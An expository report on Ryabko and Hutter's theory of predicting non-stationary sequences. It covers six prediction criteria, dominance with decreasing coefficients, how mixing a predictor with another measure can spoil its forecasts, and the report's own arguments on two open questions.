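# Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter on predicting non-stationary processes

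## The prediction problem and what counts as a good prediction

In sequence prediction, a predictor sees symbols one at a time and, before each new one, gives a probability for every symbol that could come next. The problem arises in weather forecasting, market prediction and data compression. Most of the theory makes some assumption about the data, for example that the symbols are independent or that their statistics do not change over time. Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter, then both at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, made no such assumptions. They took two arbitrary probability laws, one to generate the data and one to supply the forecasts, and asked under what conditions the forecasts become accurate.

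Ryabko and Hutter first published the work in 2006, as *Sequence prediction for non-stationary processes* in the proceedings of a Dagstuhl seminar and as the arXiv preprint *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*. A paper with the preprint's title followed at the IEEE International Symposium on Information Theory (ISIT) in 2007, and the journal version, *Predicting non-stationary processes*, appeared in *Applied Mathematics Letters* in May 2008.

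The symbols come from a finite alphabet, in the simplest case {0, 1}. A measure assigns a probability to every finite beginning of an infinite sequence, so that the probabilities of 00 and 01 add up to that of 0, and so on. The source μ is the unknown measure that generates the data. The predictor ρ is also a measure, and any forecasting rule defines one. Multiplying the rule's successive forecasts gives the probability of the whole sequence so far, and dividing ρ(x₁…xₙa) by ρ(x₁…xₙ) recovers the forecast for the symbol a, written ρ(a | x₁…xₙ). The target is μ's own conditional probabilities, because even someone who knew μ could not forecast better than that. For a fair coin, the perfect forecast is ½ at every toss, regardless of how the coin lands.

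No predictor reaches this target for every source. For any predictor ρ on the alphabet {0, 1}, an opponent can build a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which ρ gives the smaller probability, or either one if there is a tie. A source that produces this sequence with certainty is a valid measure, and it gives each symbol in the sequence probability 1, while ρ never gives that symbol more than ½. Daniil Ryabko (2020) states more generally, in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, that for any ρ on an alphabet of m symbols there is a sequence whose first n symbols get a probability of at most m⁻ⁿ from ρ, for every n. Always forecasting equal probabilities, without looking at the data, does no worse on that sequence. One therefore has to assume that the source belongs to some class and look for a single predictor that works for every member.

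### Three classes with known predictors

Laplace asked how probable a sunrise is tomorrow if the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years. He treated the days as independent trials with one fixed, unknown probability, which makes the source i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). If k of the first n symbols of a binary sequence are 1s, his rule gives the next symbol a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) of being a 1. Boris Ryabko (2008), in *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series*, applies this rule to the string 01010. Here n = 5 and k = 2, so the rule gives 3/7 to a 1 and 4/7 to a 0. The probabilities it gives to the five symbols in turn, ½ · ⅓ · 2/4 · 2/5 · 3/6, multiply to 1/60, which is the probability that Laplace's measure gives to the whole string.

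On i.i.d. data, the fraction of 1s converges to their true probability and the added 1 and 2 matter less and less, so the forecasts converge to the truth almost surely (with probability 1 under the source). Outside that class, the rule can fail completely. On the alternating sequence 010101…, it never assigns the symbol that actually comes next a probability above ½, so the opponent could have chosen this sequence even though it is very regular.

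The rule extends to sources with a memory of m symbols, where the next symbol depends only on the last m. The predictor keeps separate counts for each context of m symbols and applies the rule within the context that has just occurred. The class of all stationary sources is much larger. Their probabilities stay the same under a shift in time, and their memory may have no bound. Boris Ryabko found a predictor for this class in *Prediction of Random Sequences and Universal Coding* (1988). It is a mixture, a weighted sum of measures with positive weights that sum to 1, and its components are count-based predictors for memory 0, 1, 2 and so on. In his 2008 account, memory 0 has weight 1 − 1/log₂3, about 0.37, and memory 1 about 0.13, though any positive weights will do.

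Finite memories are enough because the uncertainty about the next symbol, given the last m symbols, falls towards a limit as m grows. A long enough finite memory therefore predicts almost as well as the whole past. Not knowing which m to use adds little loss, because the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the component with weight w by at most log(1/w). This bound is a constant, so it vanishes when divided by the number of steps, and the mixture's time-averaged error tends to 0.

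It does not tend to 0 at every step, and no predictor can make it do so for all stationary sources. Boris Ryabko proved this in the same 1988 paper. *Predicting the outcomes of every process…* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2015) notes that D. H. Bailey had reached the result independently in an unpublished 1976 thesis. *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* (Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz, 1998) gives a simplified proof that most readers can follow.

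Their source runs on hidden states 0, 1, 2, …. It moves from 0 to 1 and then to 2. From each state from 2 upwards, it climbs one state or drops back to 0, each with probability ½. An observer sees only the states' labels. States 0 and 1 have label 0, and the even states from 2 upwards have label 1. The opponent, knowing the predictor, chooses the labels of the odd states 3, 5, 7, … one after another. When the source first reaches state 2k, the true probability that the next symbol is a 1 is ½ if state 2k+1 has label 1, and 0 if it has label 0. The forecast at that moment cannot depend on this label, which has not yet appeared. So the opponent picks label 1 if the forecast for a 1 is more likely to lie below ¼ than above it, and label 0 otherwise. Either way, the more likely kind of forecast is off by at least ¼, and with probability at least 1/8 such misses occur infinitely often. They also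 become exponentially rare, because each new height takes far longer to reach than the last, so they do not stop the time-averaged error from tending to zero.

Ray Solomonoff's class is of another kind. It contains every computable measure, that is, every measure whose probabilities a program can calculate to any wanted accuracy, stationary or not. There are only countably many programs, so one can list these measures as ν₁, ν₂, … and mix them all:

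ξ = w₁ν₁ + w₂ν₂ + …, with every weight positive.

Any mixture ρ of measures μ₁, μ₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, … forecasts by reweighting its components in the light of the data:

ρ(a | x₁…xₙ) = Σₖ Wₖ · μₖ(a | x₁…xₙ), where Wₖ = wₖ μₖ(x₁…xₙ) / Σⱼ wⱼ μⱼ(x₁…xₙ).

Wₖ is the posterior weight of component k. Take two coins, one with probability ½ for a 1 and one with ¾, and start them at equal weight. After the data 11 they have given those data probabilities of 1/4 and 9/16, so their weights are now 4/13 and 9/13, and the mixture forecasts another 1 with probability 35/52, about 0.67. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the forecasts of ξ converge to the true probabilities almost surely, at every step, for any computable source. The price is that ξ itself is not computable. (In some versions of ξ the weights sum to less than 1 and the components are "semi-measures", whose probabilities may fall short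 of 1 in total. Ryabko and Hutter treat the difference as immaterial for prediction.)

### Six criteria and how they are related

The three solutions already succeed in different senses, so the word "predicts" needs a definition, or rather several. Write h for the history x₁…xₙ₋₁. Ryabko and Hutter measure the error at step n in two ways, by absolute distance and by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

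aₙ = Σₓ |μ(x | h) − ρ(x | h)|

dₙ = Σₓ μ(x | h) · ln( μ(x | h) / ρ(x | h) )

KL divergence is the expected extra logarithmic loss, at one step, from forecasting with ρ instead of μ. In data compression, it is the expected extra code length. For Laplace's rule on binary i.i.d. data, Boris Ryabko gives an upper bound of 1/(n+1) on the expected KL divergence after n symbols.

Each of the two errors can tend to 0 in three senses. In every-step prediction, the error at each step tends to 0 almost surely. In time-average prediction, the average error over the first n steps tends to 0 almost surely. In expected time-average prediction, the expectation of that average, taken over the data, tends to 0. The last sense is the most convenient for KL divergence because n times the expected average equals the expectation of ln( μ(x₁…xₙ) / ρ(x₁…xₙ) ), which does not involve the individual forecasts.

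A seventh criterion is far stronger. Total variation is the largest gap between the conditional probabilities of μ and ρ over all events, including events about the infinite future such as "the symbol 1 appears infinitely often". A predictor succeeds in this sense if that gap tends to 0 almost surely. The implications among all seven, with a for absolute distance and d for KL divergence, are these:

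```
                    d, every step  ⇒  d, time average     d, expected time average
                          ⇓                  ⇓                       ⇓
total variation  ⇒  a, every step  ⇒  a, time average  ⇒  a, expected time average
```

Ryabko and Hutter's list of implications is complete, so one criterion implies another only if a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second. None of the arrows can be reversed.

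The downward arrows come from Pinsker's inequality, aₙ² ≤ 2dₙ, which makes the absolute distance small whenever the KL divergence is. The bound is nearly tight for Laplace's forecast after 01010 if the source is a fair coin. The forecasts 4/7 and 3/7 are each off by 1/14, so a = 1/7 and a² ≈ 0.0204, while 2d ≈ 0.0206. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the inequality also holds for time averages and their expectations. A small absolute distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence. A forecast of 0 for a symbol whose true probability is one in a million adds almost nothing to the absolute distance but makes the KL divergence infinite.

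This also explains the missing arrow in the upper row. Absolute distance never exceeds 2, so a rare run of bad forecasts can add at most twice its probability to the expectation. If the time average converges to 0 almost surely, its expectation therefore does too. KL divergence has no upper bound. For example, suppose the source is a fair coin and ρ forecasts ½ at every step, except that while only 0s have appeared, it gives a 1 at step n probability exp(−2ⁿ). A 1 almost surely appears eventually, and ρ's forecasts are exactly right from then on, so its time-average divergence tends to 0. But a run of n − 1 zeros has probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, and the divergence after it is about 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected divergence at step n stays close to 1 as n grows.

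### Predicting the whole future

In total variation, ρ predicts a source μ exactly when μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ρ, meaning that every event with probability 0 under ρ also has probability 0 under μ. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this condition is sufficient.

The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, uses the ratio Zₙ = μ(x₁…xₙ)/ρ(x₁…xₙ). Under absolute continuity, this ratio converges almost surely under the source to a finite, positive limit Z. The total variation gap after n symbols equals the conditional expectation of |Z − Zₙ| under ρ, divided by 2Zₙ. The numerator, which is the expected distance between the ratio and its limit, tends to 0, while the denominator converges to a positive number, so the gap tends to 0. Intuitively, lasting disagreement about the future would keep changing the ratio and prevent it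 from converging.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the converse in 1994, so prediction in total variation is equivalent to absolute continuity. If absolute continuity fails, some event A has probability 0 under ρ but positive probability under μ. The conditional probability of A then stays at 0 under ρ after any finite history, but under μ it tends to 1 on the sequences in A, so the gap between the two tends to 1 on those sequences. Kalai and Lehrer also studied "weak merging", the one-step version in which only forecasts of the next symbol have to converge. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, have since used it to characterise which individual sequences count as random.

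Solomonoff's convergence result for computable sources follows directly from the 1962 theorem. The mixture ξ assigns every event at least wᵢ times the probability that νᵢ assigns it. Each νᵢ is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, so ξ predicts νᵢ in total variation.

No predictor, however, can meet the criterion for the class of all i.i.d. sources. Daniil Ryabko shows this with limiting frequencies. For each p between 0 and 1, let Tₚ be the set of binary sequences in which the fraction of 1s tends to p. By the law of large numbers, the i.i.d. source with parameter p gives Tₚ probability 1. A predictor that predicted all these sources in total variation would have to give every Tₚ a positive probability. But the sets do not overlap, so at most ten of them can have probability 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. Only countably many of the sets can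 therefore have positive probability, while there are uncountably many values of p.

On a fair coin, the forecast that Laplace's rule gives for the next toss converges to ½. Yet Laplace's measure, which averages uniformly over all values of p, assigns probability 0 to the event that the frequency tends to exactly ½, even after any amount of data. The true probability of that event is 1, so the total variation gap stays at 1 forever. Total variation is therefore too strict a standard for most purposes, and a predictor can meet weaker standards without absolute continuity.

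### The two questions

Ryabko and Hutter ask under which conditions a measure ρ predicts a measure μ, and for which classes of measures there is a predictor that predicts every member. The economists Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky had studied a question close to the second in 1999. They started from a prior probability distribution over the class and found necessary and sufficient conditions for the resulting Bayesian predictor to succeed on almost every source under that prior. Ryabko and Hutter did not want to assume a prior, because it is unclear which one to choose for a large class with no natural parameters, and the sources that matter may be in a set to which the prior gives probability zero.

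Ryabko and Hutter's motive was to study agents that learn by acting. Daniil Ryabko (2009) explains this most plainly in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*: an agent in an unknown environment must at least predict how that environment will respond, and the response may depend on what the agent does. An agent that explores keeps changing its behaviour as it learns, so the data it receives are non-stationary even if the environment follows fixed rules. The 1988 predictor has no guarantee for such data. Assuming computability instead leads to a predictor that no program can run. Ryabko and Hutter looked for a condition on μ and ρ alone. They weakened absolute continuity to a requirement on finite sequences, which they call dominance with decreasing coefficients. It requires ρ to give each sequence of length n at least a fraction cₙ of the probability that μ gives it,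 where cₙ may shrink as n grows.

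## How much probability a predictor must give to the true source's sequences

In symbols, ρ dominates μ with coefficients c₁, c₂, … if every cₙ is positive and

ρ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ cₙ · μ(x₁…xₙ)

for every n and every sequence of n symbols. The results below depend on how fast the coefficients shrink, which is easier to follow on a logarithmic scale, so write bₙ = ln(1/cₙ). In data compression, a measure that gives a sequence probability q corresponds to a code of about log₂(1/q) bits for it. Dominance then means that ρ's code is longer than μ's by at most bₙ/ln 2 bits on any sequence of length n.

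If ρ gives every finite sequence a positive probability, valid coefficients exist for every source. The largest valid cₙ is the smallest ratio ρ(x₁…xₙ)/μ(x₁…xₙ) over the sequences that μ can produce. This minimum never increases with n, because the ratio for a sequence is at least a weighted average of the ratios for its one-symbol continuations. One can therefore always choose a non-decreasing bₙ.

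### From constant to exponentially small coefficients

A mixture dominates each of its components with a constant, namely the component's weight.

For Laplace's rule on binary data, the coefficients shrink slowly. If k of the n symbols are 1s, multiplying the rule's forecasts gives

ρ(x₁…xₙ) = k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!

whatever the order of the symbols. An i.i.d. source that emits a 1 with probability p gives the same sequence probability pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The ratio of the two is

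μ(x₁…xₙ)/ρ(x₁…xₙ) = (n+1) · [n!/(k!(n−k)!)] · pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The expression after the factor n+1 is the probability that the source emits exactly k 1s in n steps. This is at most 1, so Laplace's measure dominates every i.i.d. binary source with cₙ = 1/(n+1). The bound is exact when p = 1 and the sequence consists only of 1s. For most sequences, the source's probability is less than n+1 times Laplace's. For example, Laplace's measure gives 01010 a probability of 1/60, and no i.i.d. source gives it more than about 0.0346, the value at p = 0.4. The ratio is about 2.1, compared with the bound of 6.

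Ryabko and Hutter note that for the version of the rule with a memory of m symbols, which has 2ᵐ contexts on binary data, 1/cₙ grows no faster than a constant times n to the power 2ᵐ. This bound is still polynomial in n, so bₙ is of the order of ln n.

At the other extreme, a predictor that always forecasts ½ gives every binary sequence of length n probability 2⁻ⁿ. No source gives a sequence probability greater than 1, so this predictor dominates every source with cₙ = 2⁻ⁿ. Yet on a source that emits only 1s, its forecast is off by ½ at every step. Dominance with exponentially decreasing coefficients therefore doesn't guarantee that a predictor's error shrinks.

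### Subexponential coefficients are enough in expectation

Ryabko and Hutter's first theorem is that anything slower than exponential suffices for the weakest kind of prediction. If bₙ/n tends to 0, then ρ predicts μ in expected time-average KL divergence. The proof takes one line of algebra. Write hₜ for the history before step t and E for expectation under μ:

E[d₁ + … + dₙ] = E[ Σₜ ln( μ(xₜ | hₜ)/ρ(xₜ | hₜ) ) ] = E[ ln( μ(x₁…xₙ)/ρ(x₁…xₙ) ) ] ≤ bₙ.

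The first equality holds because dₜ is the expected log ratio at step t, given the history. The second holds because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, and by the chain rule the product of the conditional probabilities is the probability of the whole sequence. Dominance then caps the ratio at 1/cₙ, and dividing by n shows that the expected time-average divergence is at most bₙ/n. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected time-average absolute distance is at most √(2bₙ/n), so it also tends to 0.

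For Laplace's rule after 1,000 symbols, the bound is ln(1,001)/1,000, which is about 0.0069 nats, or 0.01 bits, per symbol. The version with a memory of three symbols has eight contexts, and the same calculation gives about 0.06 bits per symbol. For the predictor that always assigns probability ½ to each symbol, the bound is one bit per symbol regardless of the length of the data, which is exactly its loss on the source that emits only 1s.

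Economists studying decision-making reached closely related results. In *Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning* (2008), Gossner and Tomala bounded the expected average distance between an observer's forecasts and the true probabilities by a function of the relative entropy over the first n observations, which is the expectation of the log ratio above. They used the bound to study how much an agent loses in sequential decision problems by not knowing the true probabilities. In *Relative Entropy in Sequential Decision Problems* (1999), Lehrer and Smorodinsky showed that an agent whose beliefs have low relative entropy to the truth eventually behaves optimally.

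### From the expectation to a single run

A small expected error does not guarantee a small error on the one sequence a forecaster sees. Ryabko and Hutter's second theorem shows that the time-averaged error converges to zero almost surely, in both KL divergence and absolute distance, if the sum of bₙ²/n² is finite. Polynomially decreasing coefficients cₙ satisfy this condition, as does cₙ = exp(−√n/ln n).

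Their proof compares the divergence dₜ with lₜ = ln( μ(xₜ | hₜ)/ρ(xₜ | hₜ) ), the log ratio for the symbol that occurred. The average of l₁, …, lₙ is at most bₙ/n, and it cannot stay below 0 by any fixed amount because ρ(x₁…xₙ)/μ(x₁…xₙ) almost surely converges to a finite limit. So this average tends to 0. The proof then shows that the average of the differences lₜ − dₜ also tends to 0. Given the history, each difference has expectation 0, so their running total is a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. A law of large numbers for martingales applies if the differences do not vary too much. After setting aside large negative values of the log ratio, Ryabko and Hutter bound the n-th difference by bₙ + ln n, which turns the law's variance condition into the condition on bₙ²/n².

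The table at the end of their treatment gives a different condition, that the sum of bₙ/n² is finite, with bₙ not squared. Ryabko's book repeats this mismatch between theorem and table. The table's condition is weaker. For example, it allows cₙ = exp(−√n), for which the theorem's sum is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … and diverges. The following argument, which is this report's and not Ryabko and Hutter's, shows that the weaker condition is still sufficient.

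Let Dₙ = d₁ + … + dₙ. Its expectation is at most bₙ, so by Markov's inequality, Dₙ exceeds εn with probability at most bₙ/(εn), for any ε > 0. We need this bound only when n is a power of two. Since bₙ is non-decreasing, each of the n terms bⱼ/j² with j from n to 2n − 1 is at least bₙ/(2n)², so their sum is at least bₙ/(4n). The sum of bₙ/n over all powers of two is therefore at most four times the sum of all the bⱼ/j², which is finite. So the probabilities that Dₙ > εn at powers of two have a finite sum, and by the Borel-Cantelli lemma, almost surely only finitely many of these events occur. Since Dₙ never decreases, at any time m between a power of two n and 2n, the average Dₘ/m is at most D₂ₙ/n, which is at most 2ε once n is large. As ε was arbitrary, the time average almost surely tends to 0.

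This proof needs no martingales, and it covers coefficients as small as exp(−n/(ln n)²).

### Errors at single steps can recur forever

No rate of decrease in the coefficients cₙ, however slow, guarantees every-step prediction. Take a source that emits only 1s, and let ρ forecast a 1 with certainty except at times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it gives a 1 probability ½. By time 1,024, ρ has made ten bad forecasts and assigned the sequence a probability of 1/1,024. It dominates the source with cₙ of at least 1/n, but at every power of two the absolute distance is 1 and the KL divergence is ln 2. Spacing the bad forecasts further apart can make cₙ tend to 0 as slowly as one likes, but ρ still makes infinitely many of them.

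Laplace's rule gives the same 1,024 symbols probability 1/1,025, so its total logarithmic loss is almost the same. But it spreads the loss over all the steps, and its forecast for the 1,024th symbol is off by less than 0.001. The coefficients bound the total loss but don't constrain how it is distributed over time.

If the coefficients cₙ never fall below some constant c > 0, the expected divergence summed over all future steps is at most ln(1/c). The sum is therefore almost surely finite, so its terms tend to 0.

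Ryabko and Hutter's table collects the answers. "Yes" means that the condition on the left guarantees prediction in that sense:

| Condition | KL: expected time average | KL: time average | KL: every step | Absolute: expected time average | Absolute: time average | Absolute: every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bₙ/n → 0 | yes | open | no | yes | open | no |
| sum of bₙ/n² finite | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
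| cₙ ≥ c > 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### The two open entries

The open entries concern coefficients that are only just subexponential, such as exp(−n/ln n). Ryabko and Hutter asked in 2006 whether these suffice for almost sure time-average prediction, at least in absolute distance, and Ryabko still listed the question as open in his 2020 book. The two arguments below are this report's own, and they give different answers for the two kinds of error.

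**Absolute distance: yes.** The proof uses the squared Hellinger distance between the true probabilities and the forecasts, Σₓ (√μ(x | h) − √ρ(x | h))². Ryabko and Hutter mention Hellinger distance as a further measure of error, and Huttegger and colleagues use it alongside KL divergence in their work on random sequences. Let sₜ be the sum of √( μ(x | hₜ) · ρ(x | hₜ) ) over the symbols x. It equals 1 if the forecast is exact and is smaller otherwise, and the squared Hellinger distance at step t is 2 − 2sₜ. Now consider

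Mₙ = √( ρ(x₁…xₙ)/μ(x₁…xₙ) ) / (s₁s₂…sₙ).

At each step, the square root gains a factor √( ρ(xₜ | hₜ)/μ(xₜ | hₜ) ), whose expected value under μ is exactly sₜ. Dividing by sₜ brings the expected factor to 1, so Mₙ is a martingale with mean 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds n² with probability at most 1/n². These probabilities have a finite sum, so almost surely Mₙ ≤ n² from some time on. Taking logarithms and doubling gives

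−2 ln(s₁s₂…sₙ) ≤ ln( μ(x₁…xₙ)/ρ(x₁…xₙ) ) + 4 ln n ≤ bₙ + 4 ln n.

Since −ln s ≥ 1 − s, the left side is at least the sum of the squared Hellinger distances up to time n. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the squared absolute distance is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance, so the average of aₜ² over the first n steps is at most 4(bₙ + 4 ln n)/n. If bₙ/n tends to 0, this bound does too, and so does the average of aₜ.

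The martingale Mₙ already appears in Vovk's *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2007), where two sceptics, each starting with one unit of money, bet against two forecasters. If the first forecaster announces μ's probabilities and the second announces ρ's, Mₙ is the first sceptic's capital under one of Vovk's strategies. This strategy makes money when the forecasts differ and the data still fit ρ well, which can happen only to a limited extent under μ.

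Game theory has a closely related notion, *almost weak merging*, which requires forecasts to be accurate in almost all periods. As Noguchi (2015) explains in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, for any ε > 0, the forecast must be within ε of the truth in a set of periods whose share of all periods tends to 1. This is equivalent to almost sure time-average prediction because absolute distance never exceeds 2. Lehrer and Smorodinsky introduced the notion in 1996 in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, where they gave a necessary and sufficient condition for it and many examples without absolute continuity.

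**KL divergence: no.** A single forecast can have an unlimited KL divergence, and the counterexample exploits this. Divide time into blocks, with block k running from time 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1, starting at k = 3. Before that, the source and the predictor agree. For each block, set

Jₖ = 2ᵏ/ln k and pₖ = 1/Jₖ.

At each step of block k, the source independently emits a 1 with probability pₖ and otherwise a 0. The predictor gives a 1 the far smaller probability pₖ · exp(−Jₖ) until the first 1 of the block appears, then uses the source's probabilities for the rest of the block.

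While only 0s appear in block k, ρ gives them slightly more probability than μ does, so log(μ/ρ) does not increase. The first 1 increases it by Jₖ, and the two then agree for the rest of the block. On any sequence, the log ratio up to a time n in block k is therefore at most J₃ + … + Jₖ. The last few terms dominate this sum, which is at most a constant times 2ᵏ/ln k. So the coefficients bₙ grow no faster than n/ln ln n, and bₙ/n tends to 0.

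Until the first 1 of a block, however, the divergence at every step is about pₖ · Jₖ = 1, and at least 1 − pₖ. In most blocks a 1 occurs early enough to keep the total small. But the probability that block k contains no 1 is (1 − pₖ) to the power 2ᵏ, which is about exp(−ln k) = 1/k. Since the blocks are independent and the sum of 1/k is infinite, the second half of the Borel-Cantelli lemma implies that almost surely infinitely many blocks contain no 1. Each of these blocks adds about 2ᵏ to the total divergence by time 2ᵏ⁺¹, which brings the time average to at least about ½, so the average does not tend to 0.

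In block 10, for example (times 1,024 to 2,047), the source emits a 1 with probability 0.00225 at each step. The predictor's forecast for a 1 is smaller by a factor of e⁴⁴⁵, and the block has no 1s with probability 0.0997. The failures are very rare in the long run. About six are expected in the first thousand blocks, by which time the sequence is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols long. The absolute distance is never more than 2pₖ in block k, so by that measure ρ predicts this source even at every step.

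There is a hint of the same split in Vovk's paper. His theorem on when two successful forecasters must come to agree covers a family of divergences with a parameter α strictly between −1 and 1. Hellinger distance is the case α = 0, and KL divergence is the limit at the edge of the range. Vovk notes that, because of an example by Fujiwara, the theorem can't be extended to the edge or beyond.

### Dominance is not necessary

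Ryabko and Hutter asked whether any condition on the coefficients is necessary for prediction. They suspected that some form of dominance might be, at least for time averages, but that a bound holding for every sequence was probably too strong a requirement. Ryabko (2011), in *Learnability in Problems of Sequential Inference*, describes the condition as much weaker than absolute continuity. That describes its purpose fairly, but absolute continuity does not imply the condition. In the earlier fair-coin example, the predictor gives a 1 at step n the probability exp(−2ⁿ) until the first 1 appears. The source is absolutely continuous with respect to this predictor, which therefore predicts it in total variation. But the string of n − 1 zeros followed by a 1 forces cₙ below 2ⁿ · exp(−2ⁿ), which is far smaller than the 2⁻ⁿ of a predictor that learns nothing.

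A more specific question is whether Boris Ryabko's 1988 predictor, or any other that works for all stationary sources, dominates each of them with subexponential coefficients. A short argument, again made here, shows that none does. For any predictor ρ, there is a binary sequence whose first n symbols get a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ from ρ, for every n. For each n, build a source that repeats these n symbols forever, starting at a random one of the n positions. Each such source is stationary, and so is their mixture with weights 1/(n(n+1)). The mixture gives the first n symbols of the binary sequence a probability of at least 1/(n²(n+1)), so cₙ is at most n²(n+1)/2ⁿ. This bound shrinks exponentially, yet the 1988 predictor still predicts the mixture in time average, as it does every stationary source.

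By the chain-rule identity, expected time-average KL divergence converges to zero exactly when the expected value of ln( μ(x₁…xₙ)/ρ(x₁…xₙ) ) grows more slowly than n. Subexponential dominance requires the logarithm itself to grow more slowly than n even for the worst sequence, however improbable.

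## What happens when a predictor is mixed with another measure

A mixture that contains a good predictor also contains other measures, and some of those may forecast badly. Ryabko and Hutter's second question is whether the good predictor's success survives. Let ρ predict μ in one of the senses above, let χ be any other measure, and put

ρ′ = ½(ρ + χ).

Ryabko and Hutter mix a predictor ρ with another measure χ in equal weights and call the result, ρ′, "ρ contaminated with χ". The question is whether ρ′ still predicts μ in the same sense as ρ. They use equal weights only for simplicity, and the answers are the same for any other fixed positive weights.

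Mixing is the standard way to combine predictors, so it matters whether a predictor still works after being mixed with another measure. Suppose ρ₁ predicts every source in one class and ρ₂ every source in another. If mixing never made a predictor fail, ½(ρ₁ + ρ₂) would predict every source in both classes. Laplace's rule predicts all i.i.d. sources. Solomonoff's mixture contains it along with every other computable measure, so the mixture keeps this property only if the other components don't destroy it.

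If ρ predicts μ in total variation, so does the mixture ρ′. An event with probability 0 under ρ′ also has probability 0 under ρ, so if μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ρ, it is also absolutely continuous with respect to ρ′. The weaker criteria need separate arguments, and under most of them a mixture can fail to predict μ even when ρ predicts it.

### The expected loss grows by at most one bit

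Whatever χ is, ρ′ gives every finite sequence at least half the probability that ρ gives it. The logarithm of μ/ρ′ therefore exceeds that of μ/ρ by at most ln 2. Write d′ₜ for the KL divergence of the mixture's forecast at step t. By the chain-rule identity from the previous section,

E[d′₁ + … + d′ₙ] = E[ ln( μ(x₁…xₙ)/ρ′(x₁…xₙ) ) ] ≤ E[d₁ + … + dₙ] + ln 2.

Mixing a predictor ρ in equal parts with another measure adds at most ln 2 nats, or one bit, to its total expected KL divergence from μ over n steps. This is at most (ln 2)/n per step, so if ρ predicts μ in expected time-average KL divergence, the mixture ρ′ does too. Boris Ryabko and Astola noted this in another form in 2006. For Laplace's rule after 1,000 i.i.d. symbols, mixing raises the bound on the expected divergence from 0.0069 to 0.0076 nats per symbol.

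Ryabko points out in his book that this constant, ln(1/w) for a component with weight w, does not depend on which source generates the data. It also does not depend on the posterior weights, even though these determine every forecast the mixture makes.

### Every-step prediction can fail

In one example, a source emits only 1s, and a predictor ρ gives a 1 at time n the probability n/(n+1). These probabilities tend to 1, so ρ predicts the source, with its error at each step tending to 0 in both absolute distance and KL divergence. Another measure, χ, forecasts a 1 with certainty except at times 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. At each such time n, χ gives a 1 a probability of only 1/√n.

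The forecasts of ρ multiply to 1/(n+1), so its probability for the sequence shrinks a little at every step. Between the exceptional times χ's probability stays constant, and χ therefore gains weight in the mixture. It has almost all the weight just when its forecast is worst:

| Time | χ's weight just before | χ's forecast for a 1 | Mixture's forecast for a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 1/2 | 0.56 |
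| 16 | 0.889 | 1/4 | 0.33 |
| 256 | 0.970 | 1/16 | 0.091 |
| 65,536 | 0.998 | 1/256 | 0.0058 |

At time 65,536, ρ alone would have given the certain outcome a probability of 0.99998. After the mistake, χ still has about two thirds of the weight, because it has given the sequence probability 2/65,536 and ρ has given it 1/65,537. χ's share then starts to grow again. The mixture's forecasts at the exceptional times tend to 0, so by either measure of error it does not predict the source at every step. Ryabko and Hutter modelled the example on one from 1992 by Kalai and Lehrer, in which a mixture of measures arbitrarily close to μ fails to predict μ.

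If two classes each have an every-step predictor, some predictor works for both, even though a mixture of the original two may not. This follows from a theorem of Noguchi's about what he calls conditioning rules. A conditioning rule sorts all possible histories into finitely many groups, for example by their last two symbols. A family of rules fits a source if, for any accuracy ε, it has a rule such that, from some time on, the source's next-symbol probabilities differ by at most ε within each group. Noguchi proved that a class has an every-step predictor exactly when one countable family of rules fits all its sources. If two classes each have such a family, the two families together are still countable and fit both classes. Noguchi builds the joint predictor from the symbol frequencies observed within each group, not by averaging the two original predictors.

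### Time-averaged absolute distance can fail too

In the example above, mixing harms the predictions at only a few steps. The mixture's total logarithmic loss by time 65,536 is only 10.7 nats, an average of 0.00016 per step. In Ryabko and Hutter's other counterexample, mixing does lasting harm to the predictions.

Let the source be a fair coin. The predictor ρ forecasts ½ at every step except the perfect squares, where it assigns probability 0 to the outcome 1. Its absolute distance from the source is 1 at the squares and 0 otherwise. There are at most √n squares up to n, so the time average is at most 1/√n and tends to 0. Let χ be a biased coin that lands on 1 with probability ⅓ at every toss.

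At each time step that is a perfect square, the source emits a 1 with probability ½, and the first time it does so, ρ's probability for the sequence drops to 0. There are ten squares up to time 100, so the chance that ρ still has any weight by then is 1/1,024. Once ρ has no weight, the mixture forecasts ⅓ forever and its absolute distance is ⅓ at every step, so neither the time average of the distance nor the expectation of that average tends to 0.

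Ryabko and Hutter's answers for the six criteria are these, where "yes" means that ρ′ always keeps the kind of prediction that ρ has:

| Error | Expected time average | Time average | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | yes | open | no |
| Absolute distance | no | no | no |

The fair-coin example cannot settle the open entry because its ρ has infinite KL divergence at every square and so does not predict the source in KL divergence even before mixing.

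### Two conjectures about sparse damage

In the all-1s example, χ takes over because it forecasts better than ρ at almost every step. Ryabko and Hutter inferred that an added measure might spoil a predictor only at sparse steps and leave the average unharmed. They stated two conjectures:

- **Conjecture 12.** If ρ predicts μ at every step in absolute distance, then ρ′ predicts μ in time-average absolute distance.
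- **Conjecture 13.** If ρ predicts μ in time-average KL divergence, then so does ρ′.

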